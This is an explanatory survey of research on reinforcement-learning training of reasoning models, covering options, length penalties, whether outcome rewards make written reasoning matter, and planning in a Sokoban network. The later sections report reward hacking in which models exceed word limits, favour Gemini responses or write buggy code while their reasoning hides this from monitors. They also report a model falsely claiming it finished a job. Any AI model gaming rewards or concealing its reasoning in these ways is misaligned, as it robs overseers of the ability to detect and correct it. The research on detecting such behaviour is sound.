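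Harb and colleagues assume that choosing an option takes a lot of computation and running it takes almost none. In a language model, the running stretch of text is the deliberation, and every token takes computation. Penalizing deliberation therefore makes options longer in their setting but makes a language model's reasoning shorter. Penalizing each "Wait" would be closer to the original idea, but it might only produce fewer, longer lines of thought.

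### Options inside a frozen model

If an agent learns options poorly from reward, it could get them from another source. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for options in the activations of a model trained only to predict behaviour.

They trained sequence models on recordings of expert agents visiting coloured cells in a fixed order. One environment was a seven-by-seven grid, and in the other a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", had to control eight joints. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the subgoals. The researchers then froze the model and trained a controller that modifies its activations halfway through the layers. The controller holds a short code z, which it translates into a linear change to the activations. At every step, a switch β between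 0 and 1 decides how much of a newly proposed code to let in:

$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}.$$

The controller keeps its current code when β is near 0 and replaces it when β is near 1, so the switch acts as an option's stopping rule. At this stage the controller was trained without reward to help the frozen model predict the expert's actions, and it could see the whole recording, including later steps. Its switch settled close to 0 or 1 and changed codes when the expert's subgoal changed, even though training did not penalize switching.

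Reward was used only after that, to train a new policy to choose the codes. The switch determined how long each code lasted, and everything else stayed fixed. The test tasks required longer sequences than those in the recordings. On the grid, they had twelve cells instead of six, and for the ant, four instead of three. A run earned 1 for completing the sequence and 0 otherwise, and stepping on a wrong colour ended the run.

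Kobayashi and colleagues call this method internal RL. It reached a high success rate in both environments, though they measured the ant's success relative to the expert's, which was only 70% on the test task. Sampling ordinary actions from the pretrained model succeeded about once in a million attempts, so a version of GRPO applied to those actions had almost no successes to reinforce and failed to learn within a million episodes. CompILE, an earlier method for extracting options from demonstrations, also failed to learn within that limit.

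Two other baselines also failed, and they match the two ways options collapse, which are lasting only one step and lasting the whole run. In the first, the controller switched at every step. Its success rate started fairly high but failed to improve, which suggests that long-lasting codes help with credit assignment as well as exploration. A mathematical comparison supports this, showing that gradient noise grows with the number of actions when training assigns credit to each action, but not when each code counts as one choice. In the second baseline, the controller and the sequence model learned together. At most settings, this controller switched only once, at the start, so one code covered the whole run.

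The codes controlled behavior imperfectly. Injecting a code for "go to blue" partway through the ant's run raised the share of runs that reached blue from 23% to 36%. The tasks also suited the method unusually well, because the researchers built them from subgoals in the recordings. They warn against reading too much into the size of the advantage and leave language models to future work.

Li and colleagues apply options to language models by treating each latent thought, or hidden vector, as an option. Their algorithm rewards variety in the choice of options as well as success, so that the model doesn't come to rely on a single option. They also prove that a policy learned in a simplified space of options can be as good as one learned in the original problem, provided the simplification preserves the structure of states, actions and rewards. Whether a language model's latent space meets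 that condition is an empirical question.

Their method first distils written human reasoning into a set of option vectors, which reinforcement learning can then refine. As with the frozen sequence model, the options come from demonstrations, so the method doesn't rely on outcome reward to discover them. They report competitive results on logical reasoning benchmarks.

### What different training signals do to length

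A plain outcome reward does not depend on the length of the reasoning. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) gives the example of a correct answer that receives the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Trainers who want shorter reasoning have to change the reward signal, and some changes affect length unintentionally.

Suppose a model gives four responses to one question, two right and two wrong, with one short and one long of each. The table shows the credit each token would receive. The first three columns subtract the group's average reward. The fourth, in thousandths, uses the original GRPO, which divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. The last column shows the direction of a DPO update when the short right response is preferred to the long right one.

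| Response | Outcome only | Discount of 0.9999 per token | Penalty on long right answers | GRPO divided by length | Short right preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.50 | +0.49 | +0.50 | +1.00 | up |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | +0.50 | +0.33 | +0.40 | +0.33 | down |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.50 | −0.41 | −0.45 | −1.00 | none |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.50 | −0.41 | −0.45 | −0.33 | none |

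A discount charges for tokens in absolute terms, so it weighs most heavily on problems that need long solutions.

The penalty in the third column avoids this by comparing each right answer with other right answers to the same question. It comes from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, where the reward for a response y is

$$R(y) = \mathbf{1}[y\ \text{correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{length}(y) - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)\right).$$

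The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct responses. With α = 0.2, as in the table, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.9, and even an extremely long one gets at least 0.8, so correct responses always get a higher reward than wrong ones. But the pressure to be brief doesn't fade as responses get shorter, because length is judged relative to the average and some responses will always be longer than that.

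Arora and Zanette applied this to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained to imitate its output. With α = 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on the MATH benchmark shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. With α = 0.2, its responses to AIME problems shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by two points. Raising α to 0.4 shortened responses so quickly that accuracy dropped further. Responses also became somewhat shorter with α = 0, so training on correctness does not always lengthen reasoning. The researchers suspect that the models had picked up excess length from imitation, or that the training problems were too easy.

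If every response in a group is correct, a length penalty gives the longer ones negative credit, so training discourages correct reasoning. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) includes a method, DRPO, that avoids this by giving shorter correct responses more weight while keeping the signal positive for all correct responses.

Penalising wrong answers for length carries a different risk. If the model always gets a question wrong, it can raise its reward only by giving shorter wrong answers. This may partly explain why, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* notes, restricting the penalty to right answers can make training more stable.

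Because GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, it reinforces each token of a right answer more strongly when the answer is short, and discourages each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long. A model that is usually right should therefore drift towards shorter answers, while one that is usually wrong may drift towards longer wrong answers.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also undo a carefully chosen length penalty. If all responses are right and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest response beats the average by α/2, and the standard deviation is α/√12. Its normalised advantage is therefore √3, whatever the value of α. With α = 0.1, an advantage of 0.05 becomes 1.73. When Arora and Zanette tried this normalisation, response length collapsed and accuracy fell sharply.

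They also tested the case in the table's last column by using DPO with the shortest and longest correct solutions to each problem. DPO did worse than cutting off the untrained model's responses at a token limit. Only the highest of three learning rates shortened the responses noticeably.

### Two experiments on shortening

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtFold*, identify the unnecessary parts of a correct solution by deleting steps and making the model answer immediately. They first look for the earliest point where the model can stop and still answer correctly. Then they remove steps from the middle, starting with those that receive the least attention from the answer tokens.

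If the model still gets the answer right after steps are deleted from a solution, the shortened version becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair. If it gets the answer wrong, the longer version is preferred. The DPO loss covers only selected parts of each pair, mainly the deleted steps and the step that follows the gap. Ordinary GRPO on correctness runs alongside DPO. The table gives average accuracy and tokens per response over five benchmarks, four in maths and one in science. The length penalty comes from Arora and Zanette.

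| Model | Before training | GRPO | Length penalty | ThoughtFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.6%, 10,234 | 66.3%, 10,256 | 64.2%, 4,987 | 67.4%, 4,496 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.5%, 7,305 | 70.3%, 8,194 | 68.3%, 4,877 | 72.5%, 4,191 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.9%, 10,103 | 77.1%, 9,932 | 75.9%, 6,215 | 79.0%, 5,874 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.8%, 9,131 | 79.7%, 9,259 | 77.5%, 5,867 | 80.8%, 5,536 |

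GRPO left length nearly unchanged in three models and increased it by 12% in the fourth. The length penalty cut token use by a third to a half but lowered accuracy in all four models, mostly on hard problems. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 61.5% on AIME 2025 but improved slightly on grade-school maths.

ThoughtFold's outputs were shorter and more accurate, although its gain over the untrained 7B model looks inflated. Liu and colleagues reported 85.8% for the untrained model on their MATH test, while Arora and Zanette measured about 93%. Using the higher figure would reduce the average gain from 2.8 points to 1.4.

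The loss had to be targeted. When Liu and colleagues applied the preference to whole solutions, Qwen3-8B averaged 75.8%, below plain GRPO. They attribute this to conflicting updates to steps that appear in both versions. The updates for the shared opening cancel, but after the first deletion a shared sentence follows different text in each version, so training can encourage it in one context and discourage it in the other.

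The second experiment, by An and colleagues, edited solutions in a similar way but applied the preference to whole responses. They cut each solution at the earliest point where the model, when told to answer immediately, was right in all ten samples. A larger model then helped remove unhelpful segments from the rest. The edited version became the preferred response and the longest unedited one the rejected response. The table shows accuracy and token counts for two models with 1.5 billion parameters. DeepScaleR, unlike the distilled model, had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

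| Benchmark | R1-Distill before | R1-Distill after | DeepScaleR before | DeepScaleR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.1%, 1,383 | 83.9%, 844 | 87.4%, 1,602 | 87.2%, 1,185 |
| MATH | 79.8%, 3,543 | 85.5%, 1,936 | 88.5%, 2,700 | 89.1%, 1,994 |
| AMC 2023 | 58.3%, 5,339 | 70.3%, 3,377 | 76.9%, 4,269 | 77.5%, 3,404 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.4%, 7,359 | 28.0%, 5,877 | 36.7%, 6,455 | 38.3%, 5,743 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9%, 7,237 | 21.1%, 5,689 | 29.2%, 6,420 | 27.5%, 5,821 |

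Both models used fewer tokens on every benchmark, but only the distilled model became clearly more accurate. This may be mainly because more of its responses finished within the 8,192-token limit, rather than because it reasoned better. The original model averaged 7,359 tokens on AIME 2024, so many attempts were probably cut off before reaching an answer. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Arora and Zanette measured the original model at about 84.5% on 500 MATH problems, close to the 85.5% reached here after shortening.

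This experiment also shows that whole-response preferences don't always hurt. It used a variant of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length, and the preferred responses were edited, not just short. Either difference could explain why it did better than the DPO baseline in Arora and Zanette's work.

### What shortening removes

Much of the deleted text comes after the model could already have answered. In ThoughtFold's tests on Qwen3-8B, training with cuts only at the end reduced the average length from 9,932 tokens under GRPO to 6,628. Also removing steps from the middle reduced it to 5,874. Cuts at the end thus account for about four fifths of the saving.

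In an example from An and colleagues, the model has to find the acute angle between lines with slopes 2 and 1/3. The original model finds 45°, checks that this is the acute angle, then solves the problem again with the same formula, using 1,790 tokens in total. After training, the model applies the formula once, states that 45° is acute and stops after 814 tokens. On average, the trained model also wrote "Wait" less often than the original. Liu and colleagues see the same change when they map solutions as paths between ideas. After training, the paths run almost straight instead of looping and jumping back to earlier ideas.

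Some of the wandering does harm. When An and colleagues edited solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, accuracy on them rose from zero to 15.6% for the distilled model, because the model could have answered correctly earlier but continued to a wrong answer. However, the editing procedure used the right answer to decide where to stop, while a model working alone has to recognise that point without it.

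Training a model to give shorter responses can also make it less accurate. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their shortening preferences without the GRPO reward for correctness, its responses shrank to 4,787 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 73.6%, more than three points below where it started.

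## Does training on results make the written reasoning do the work?

The shortening experiments showed that about half of some models' reasoning could be cut without making the answers worse. The remaining text might produce the answer, or it might be a plausible account of an answer the model had reached before writing. There is a theoretical reason to expect training on results to favour reasoning that helps, and some experiments support it, but in others, models got better at a task while their reasoning lost its influence on the answer.

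### Correct reasoning earns more reward

The argument for yes starts from the fact that sound reasoning usually leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this into a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the share of responses to a question whose reasoning is correct, which they define as logically accurate and complete. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance after flawed reasoning. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group, the expected advantages are then

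$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma_R}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 30% of responses reason correctly, α is 0.9 and β is 0.4. Correct reasoning gets an average advantage of +0.70 and flawed reasoning gets −0.30. Whenever α is greater than β, training makes correct reasoning more likely, even though nobody reads it.

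Wen and colleagues expect pretraining to make α greater than β in most cases, but acknowledge exceptions. In the earlier marble problem, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer every time, so β is 1 for that mistake and training on that question alone cannot discourage it.

The theorem's algebra works for any property that goes along with a higher reward, although they also present the theorem as something that sets language models apart from traditional reinforcement learning. For example, they replace "correct" with "long" to explain why the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, grew longer during training.

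For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show that correct reasoning produces the answer. Suppose a model states its answer in the first sentence and then justifies it. Correct answers usually come with sounder justifications, so α is greater than β. Training makes correct answers more common, and sound justifications become more common with them. But the justification has no advantage of its own, because it comes after the answer and can't change it.

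### Counting only answers with correct reasoning

The theorem was part of a dispute about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. Researchers often measure Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K responses to a question is right. Trained models usually do better on the first try, but earlier work found that the original model catches up when K is large. One interpretation is that training only makes the model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

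Wen and colleagues suspected that the original model was reaching many of its right answers through bad reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If G sampled responses include C right answers, and D of those also have correct reasoning, then

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

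With ten responses, four right answers and one correct chain of reasoning, Pass@5 is 98% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on maths problems with checkable answers. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up on Pass@K but stayed clearly behind on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the original model's training data ended. The difference was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the original model already solved most problems within a few tries. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

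Wen and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning because there was far too much of it for people to check. They had the model judge each solution several times and reviewed some of the hardest cases by hand. A model of that size could still miss subtle errors or reject unusual but valid arguments.

When they repeated the training themselves, the share of right answers with correct reasoning began to rise almost immediately and kept rising. But after 180 steps, a substantial fraction of the model's responses still contained flawed reasoning, even though it answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time. GRPO can't do much about this, because once every response in a group has the right answer, all the advantages are zero and the question no longer provides any signal.

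### Measuring whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Correct reasoning may still play no part in producing the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this directly by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to its eventual answer after only the first k of T reasoning tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after all of them. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

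$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. Suppose a model writes four tokens of reasoning, and the probability of its answer is 0.1 after each of the first two and 0.9 after each of the last two. With natural logarithms, the divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is about 0.37, so CIR is (0.37 + 0.37 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.18. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is zero and the reasoning has no measurable effect on the answer.

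CIR also depends on where in the text the answer becomes clear. A long solution that reaches the answer halfway through, with the rest used for checking, scores about half as high as one that reaches it at the very end.

The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues first delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning t, which leaves t′. A second model, GPT-4o mini, then follows t′ to an answer ŷ twice, once with the question q and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ:

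$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(q,t') = \hat y(t')\big].$$

Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test because reasoning can pass even if it skips some steps. But reasoning that doesn't repeat the numbers in the question may fail, even if a person who can see the question could follow it easily.

### Results on forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatic scoring. The tasks included geometry, sorting words, small sudokus and rotating matrices. The reward depended only on the answer, and the model could reason for up to 1,024 tokens.

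CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where accuracy improved by less, SR usually fell. Gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (rank correlation 0.57), but not significantly with gains in CIR.

In the geometry task, training led the model to write out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines cross. In a task with several matrix operations, its answers improved but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number puzzle. By the end of training, its entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the instructions.

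Cutting reasoning short may confuse a model and so give a misleading CIR. A second experiment avoided this problem by training separate models to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average 5.3 points less accurate than those trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. The reasoning therefore seemed to contribute nothing to accuracy on the first group of tasks.

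This is what we would expect from the policy gradient. If a model can learn to give the right answer whatever reasoning it has just written, that reasoning has no advantage, and the reward does nothing to keep it informative. The reasoning may even get shorter because, as the previous section explained, the original GRPO favours short responses when the model is usually right. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, longer reasoning also tended to have higher CIR, with a correlation of 0.70.

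The results were quite different on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where the same training by Yu and colleagues raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' results on the AIME, although Wen's group measured whether the reasoning was correct and Yu's group measured whether the model used it.

### A few examples before reinforcement learning

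A task may end training with low CIR because the model never found a useful way to reason, even if reasoning could have helped. Tasks that began with higher CIR and SR tended to end with higher values, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.62.

To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. They collected worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, and trained Qwen to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. They then applied the same reinforcement learning. The table gives approximate averages at the end of training.

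| Worked solutions per task | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked solutions but reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of them. So reasoning could help on these tasks, but training on outcome rewards had not produced useful reasoning from the original starting point. The worked solutions also showed how to do each task, which probably explains part of the gain.

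The result resembles Barzilai and colleagues' two-digit example, in which the starting policy determined whether training found the better solution. A model that reasons badly at first may do best by ignoring its reasoning, and every update then reinforces this. Even a handful of good examples at the start can change the course of training.

### Rewarding CIR and SR

Yu and colleagues also tried adding one of the two measures to the reward, with no worked solutions:

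$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

Here α and β are weights, and setting each to 1 worked best. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. With the CIR reward, accuracy rose more slowly at first. On tasks where the model began with almost no right answers, neither reward reliably helped it find more, because neither contains information about how to solve the problem.

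A model could raise its SR just by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version of SR that also deletes any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained. It is harder to rule out that the CIR reward encourages a model to delay the step that determines the answer, which would raise its CIR score without making the reasoning more useful.

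Both rewards score the reasoning text itself, so this is no longer pure outcome supervision. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), which proposes another training method for making reasoning more informative, warns that such training should not make a model better at hiding its real reasoning behind text that looks transparent, and that no training objective can guarantee it won't.

### Vestigial reasoning

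The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests that useless reasoning is often left over from earlier training, like an organ an animal no longer needs. In its main example, a model approved or rejected loan applications and was rewarded according to a simple hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The model learned to follow the rule but usually gave other reasons for its decisions.

According to the essay, the model can learn two competing ways of applying the rule. It can write down that the applicant is Canadian and act on that, or it can use the nationality directly when it writes its decision, without writing it down first. Both earn the same reward, so once the model can use the nationality directly, nothing encourages it to mention it.

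Andy Arditi, who worked on the loan experiment, tested whether the trained model's decisions depended on its written reasoning by making it give its recommendation immediately. With reasoning, its decisions matched the rewarded rule 99.5% of the time. Without reasoning, they matched it 73.6% of the time under the original instructions and 81.3% under instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

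*Vestigial reasoning in RL* concludes that the reasoning was vestigial and that the drop occurred because the model was in an unfamiliar situation. That may be right, but if half of the applications should have been approved, guessing would score 50%, and the model would have kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The reasoning may have supplied some of the advantage it lost. Yu and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because their direct-answer models had practised answering without reasoning.

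### Is correlation with reward enough?

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* makes the stronger claim that training can reinforce reasoning merely because it was correlated with reward, even if it never helped. This is true for a single update. If a model happens to mention an applicant's savings before a correct approval, the update makes that remark more likely.

Over many trajectories, though, the gradient identity rules out most such cases. If a remark about savings has no effect on the decision, the model makes mistakes after it as often as after anything else it could have written there, so the updates that make the remark more likely and those that make it less likely cancel out. Only chance and the side effects of shared weights can then make useless text more common.

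One example in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* is better explained by the written reasoning having a real effect on the decision. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve applicants whose net income is negative. A model that brings up income will usually argue for approving people with high incomes, which is wrong under this rule. Reasoning that avoids income gets more reward, so training reinforces it. The essay says that such reasoning doesn't help the model, but it does help compared with the likely alternative, because it keeps the model from arguing its way to the wrong decision.

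The central idea holds in a narrower form. Written reasoning may have a positive advantage early in training, when the model can't yet find the answer without it. As the model learns to answer directly, that advantage shrinks to zero. Without a discount or a length penalty, nothing then pushes the model to stop writing, so it keeps the behavior it learned when the reasoning was useful.

A commenter on the essay objected that a length penalty should remove most of this text. If each token carries a penalty of λ, a token with no other effect has an advantage of −λ, so training discourages it. The author agreed that a penalty would probably work, but thought it could encourage the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. The author added that, in the loan task, a penalty would probably lead the model to write nothing, and readers would lose even an unreliable clue to how it had learned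 to decide.

### When the reward departs from the stated task

In the studies discussed so far, the reward mostly matched what the prompt asked for. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) examines what happens to the reasoning when the two differ. Yan and Hewitt trained pairs of models from the same starting point on identical prompts. They rewarded the control model in each pair for doing the stated task and the "misaligned" model for doing something else. The table shows how often each kind of model did what only the wrong reward favoured, which the paper calls hacking. The ranges cover three base models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

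| Stated task | What the wrong reward favoured | Control models | Misaligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Going over the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Judge two responses fairly | Preferring the one written by Gemini | 0% | 93–100% |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 11–15% | 59–67% |

In the judging task, people had rated the two responses as equally good, so a fair score was an even split. On average, the misaligned models hacked 87% of the time and the control models 5%.

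Yan and Hewitt then gave only the reasoning, without the output, to a second language model, the monitor, which had to decide whether the first was pursuing the stated task. The monitor caught only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, the models wrote mostly about staying within the limit and then produced responses up to three times too long. In the coding task, some discussed their solution in detail, which let the monitor find the bug. In other training runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". A stronger monitor did somewhat better on these two tasks but not on the judging task, where the models rarely mentioned their bias.

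Another experiment suggests that the models made at least some use of their reasoning. Yan and Hewitt gave the reasoning of misaligned models to the original, untrained models and had them write the response. They had set each word limit so that about one in ten of the original model's responses would exceed it. With the misaligned models' reasoning, 85–93% of responses exceeded the limit.

So the reasoning did affect the length of the response, because it often listed many topics to cover, and a model that follows such a list will write too much. Listing topics affected the reward, so training could reinforce it. Remarks about the limit apparently did little to shorten the response, so training put little pressure on the model to drop them. Reasoning can therefore have a strong causal effect on a result without showing a reader what the model has learned to do.

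The contradiction between prompt and reward was not the whole cause. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor did worse on two of the three models and better on the third, whose reasoning listed even more topics.

### Putting the reward into words

These models tended to write about what was in the prompt, so Yan and Hewitt tried putting the actual reward there. Their method does not require anyone to know in advance what is wrong with the reward:

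1. Train a model as usual and save some of its outputs with their rewards.
2. Ask a language model to propose eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favour.
3. Keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward when it appears in the prompt.
4. Start training again, with the description in the prompt for half of the responses to each question. When updating the model, remove the description, so that the model learns to write about the reward without being told about it.

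Using the description for only half of the responses was important. In early experiments, every prompt included it, and nearly all the reasoning mentioned it. Training could not reinforce these mentions because good and bad responses both contained them.

After the new training, the monitor caught 85% of the hacks. One model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution" and then produced one. Yan and Hewitt scored the monitor by multiplying the rate at which it flagged misaligned models by the rate at which it left control models unflagged. Guessing by coin flip would score 0.25. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.59. On a stricter measure, which also penalises the monitor for flagging misaligned models when they don't hack, it rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

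The models still hacked 79% of the time, so the method mostly made the problem visible without fixing it. It also led to false alarms in the judging task, where the *correct* reward was described as scoring the responses equally "regardless of response quality". Reasoning that repeats this description can look like misbehaviour.

### OpenAI's training runs

Results from much larger models were more encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) tested OpenAI's models on 13 evaluations of monitorability, which it defines as how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour. For example, an evaluation might give the model an impossible coding task and test whether its reasoning reveals that it cheated to pass the tests.

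In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, average monitorability rose considerably at the start and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. Monitorability largely rose and fell with the amount of reasoning the models wrote. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning at this scale did not meaningfully reduce monitorability.

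OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same work, explains why this might be so. Training favours reasoning that helps the model get a good answer, and if nobody penalises the content of that reasoning, the model has no incentive to hide anything. The summary also stresses that the evidence comes from only two runs. The monitors were also OpenAI's own models, which may find the reasoning of related models easier to read.

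### What explains the different results

The most important condition seems to be whether the model needs to write out any reasoning to get its reward. It usually does on hard maths problems, where the reasoning became more correct and more influential. On many of the ReasoningGym tasks it didn't, and the reasoning often got worse. OpenAI's evaluations fit this pattern. Among the tests for misbehaviour in the final result, Guan and colleagues found clear cases of reasoning that didn't reveal the misbehaviour only when tools failed and the model pretended to have finished the job. That lie takes no planning, so the model doesn't have to write about it first.

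Yan and Hewitt's tasks are similar in that favouring Gemini or writing too much takes little reasoning. Each of their models was also trained on a narrow set of prompts until a single hack became routine. A large training run, by contrast, covers many kinds of problems, and most of its rewards presumably match the stated task.

The tests also differ in difficulty. Some of OpenAI's evaluations add a hint to the prompt and test whether the model used it, so a monitor can check for mentions of the hint. Yan and Hewitt deliberately used the same prompts for both kinds of model, so their monitor had no similarly obvious clue to check for.

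Monitoring depended on whether the written reasoning contained something that predicted the output, and length alone didn't ensure that. OpenAI's models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and the misaligned models in the word-limit task wrote only 120 to 160 words of reasoning on average. But when Yan and Hewitt removed the limit from the prompt, the 20-billion-parameter model had a monitoring score of 0.14, compared with 0.51 for the 120-billion-parameter model, even though the smaller model wrote slightly more reasoning.

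If models rely on written reasoning mainly when they need it, the results should change as models get better at solving problems without writing. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this is happening at OpenAI. Models that are better at predicting text before reinforcement learning can solve more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what their reasoning shows. They expect models to become harder to monitor as a result. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than in earlier models, but a comparison between finished models cannot show how much of the decline came from training on results.

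## Does it also shape computation that is never written down?

Some of the models in the previous section got better at a task while their written reasoning lost its influence on the answer, so the useful computation must have happened in their activations. Training on results changes activations even though nobody scores them, and it does so more directly than it changes written tokens.

### How a reward reaches the activations

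A written token is a random choice, and training can only make that choice more or less likely. An activation is the result of a calculation, so the trainer can work out how a small change in it would affect the output. Suppose a network makes K passes over an input x before it chooses an action a. Each pass turns the previous activations into new ones, $h_k = f_\theta(h_{k-1}, x)$, and the last set determines the probability of the action. By the chain rule,

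$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial h_K}\,\frac{\partial h_K}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(h_{k-1},x)}{\partial \theta},$$

plus a term for the weights that convert $h_K$ into probabilities. The trainer multiplies all of this by the action's advantage.

The middle factor measures how much pass k influences the final activations. If a small change in what a pass computes would not alter the action's probability, that pass receives no gradient, even on a single trajectory. A useless written token does receive a gradient on every trajectory, and these gradients cancel only when averaged over many trajectories. The advantage is still as noisy as before.

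So rewarding results could, in principle, produce useful hidden steps. Networks that cannot write anything down are the easiest place to study whether this happens in practice.

### A network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve, and a good player has to look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used a version with an eight-by-eight grid, four boxes and four targets.

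Programs such as MuZero do this with an explicit search, using a learned model of the game to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. The network that Bush and colleagues studied has neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. It is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a type of network that other researchers introduced in 2019. It makes three passes, called ticks, through its three recurrent layers before every move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

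The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning for 250 million moves. The usual Sokoban reward gives credit for each box that reaches a target as well as for solving the puzzle, so the network gets more feedback than a single reward at the end. But the reward depends only on the board, not on the ticks.

Earlier work had shown that such networks play Sokoban better than MuZero and improve with extra time, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore set out to show that the network plans, meaning that it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them.

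They first looked for the plans with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later in the game and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for that square and had 160 parameters, too few for the probe to compute a plan by itself.

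The probes did far better than probes given the board itself instead of the activations. Adding the activations for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns. When drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though some had gaps.

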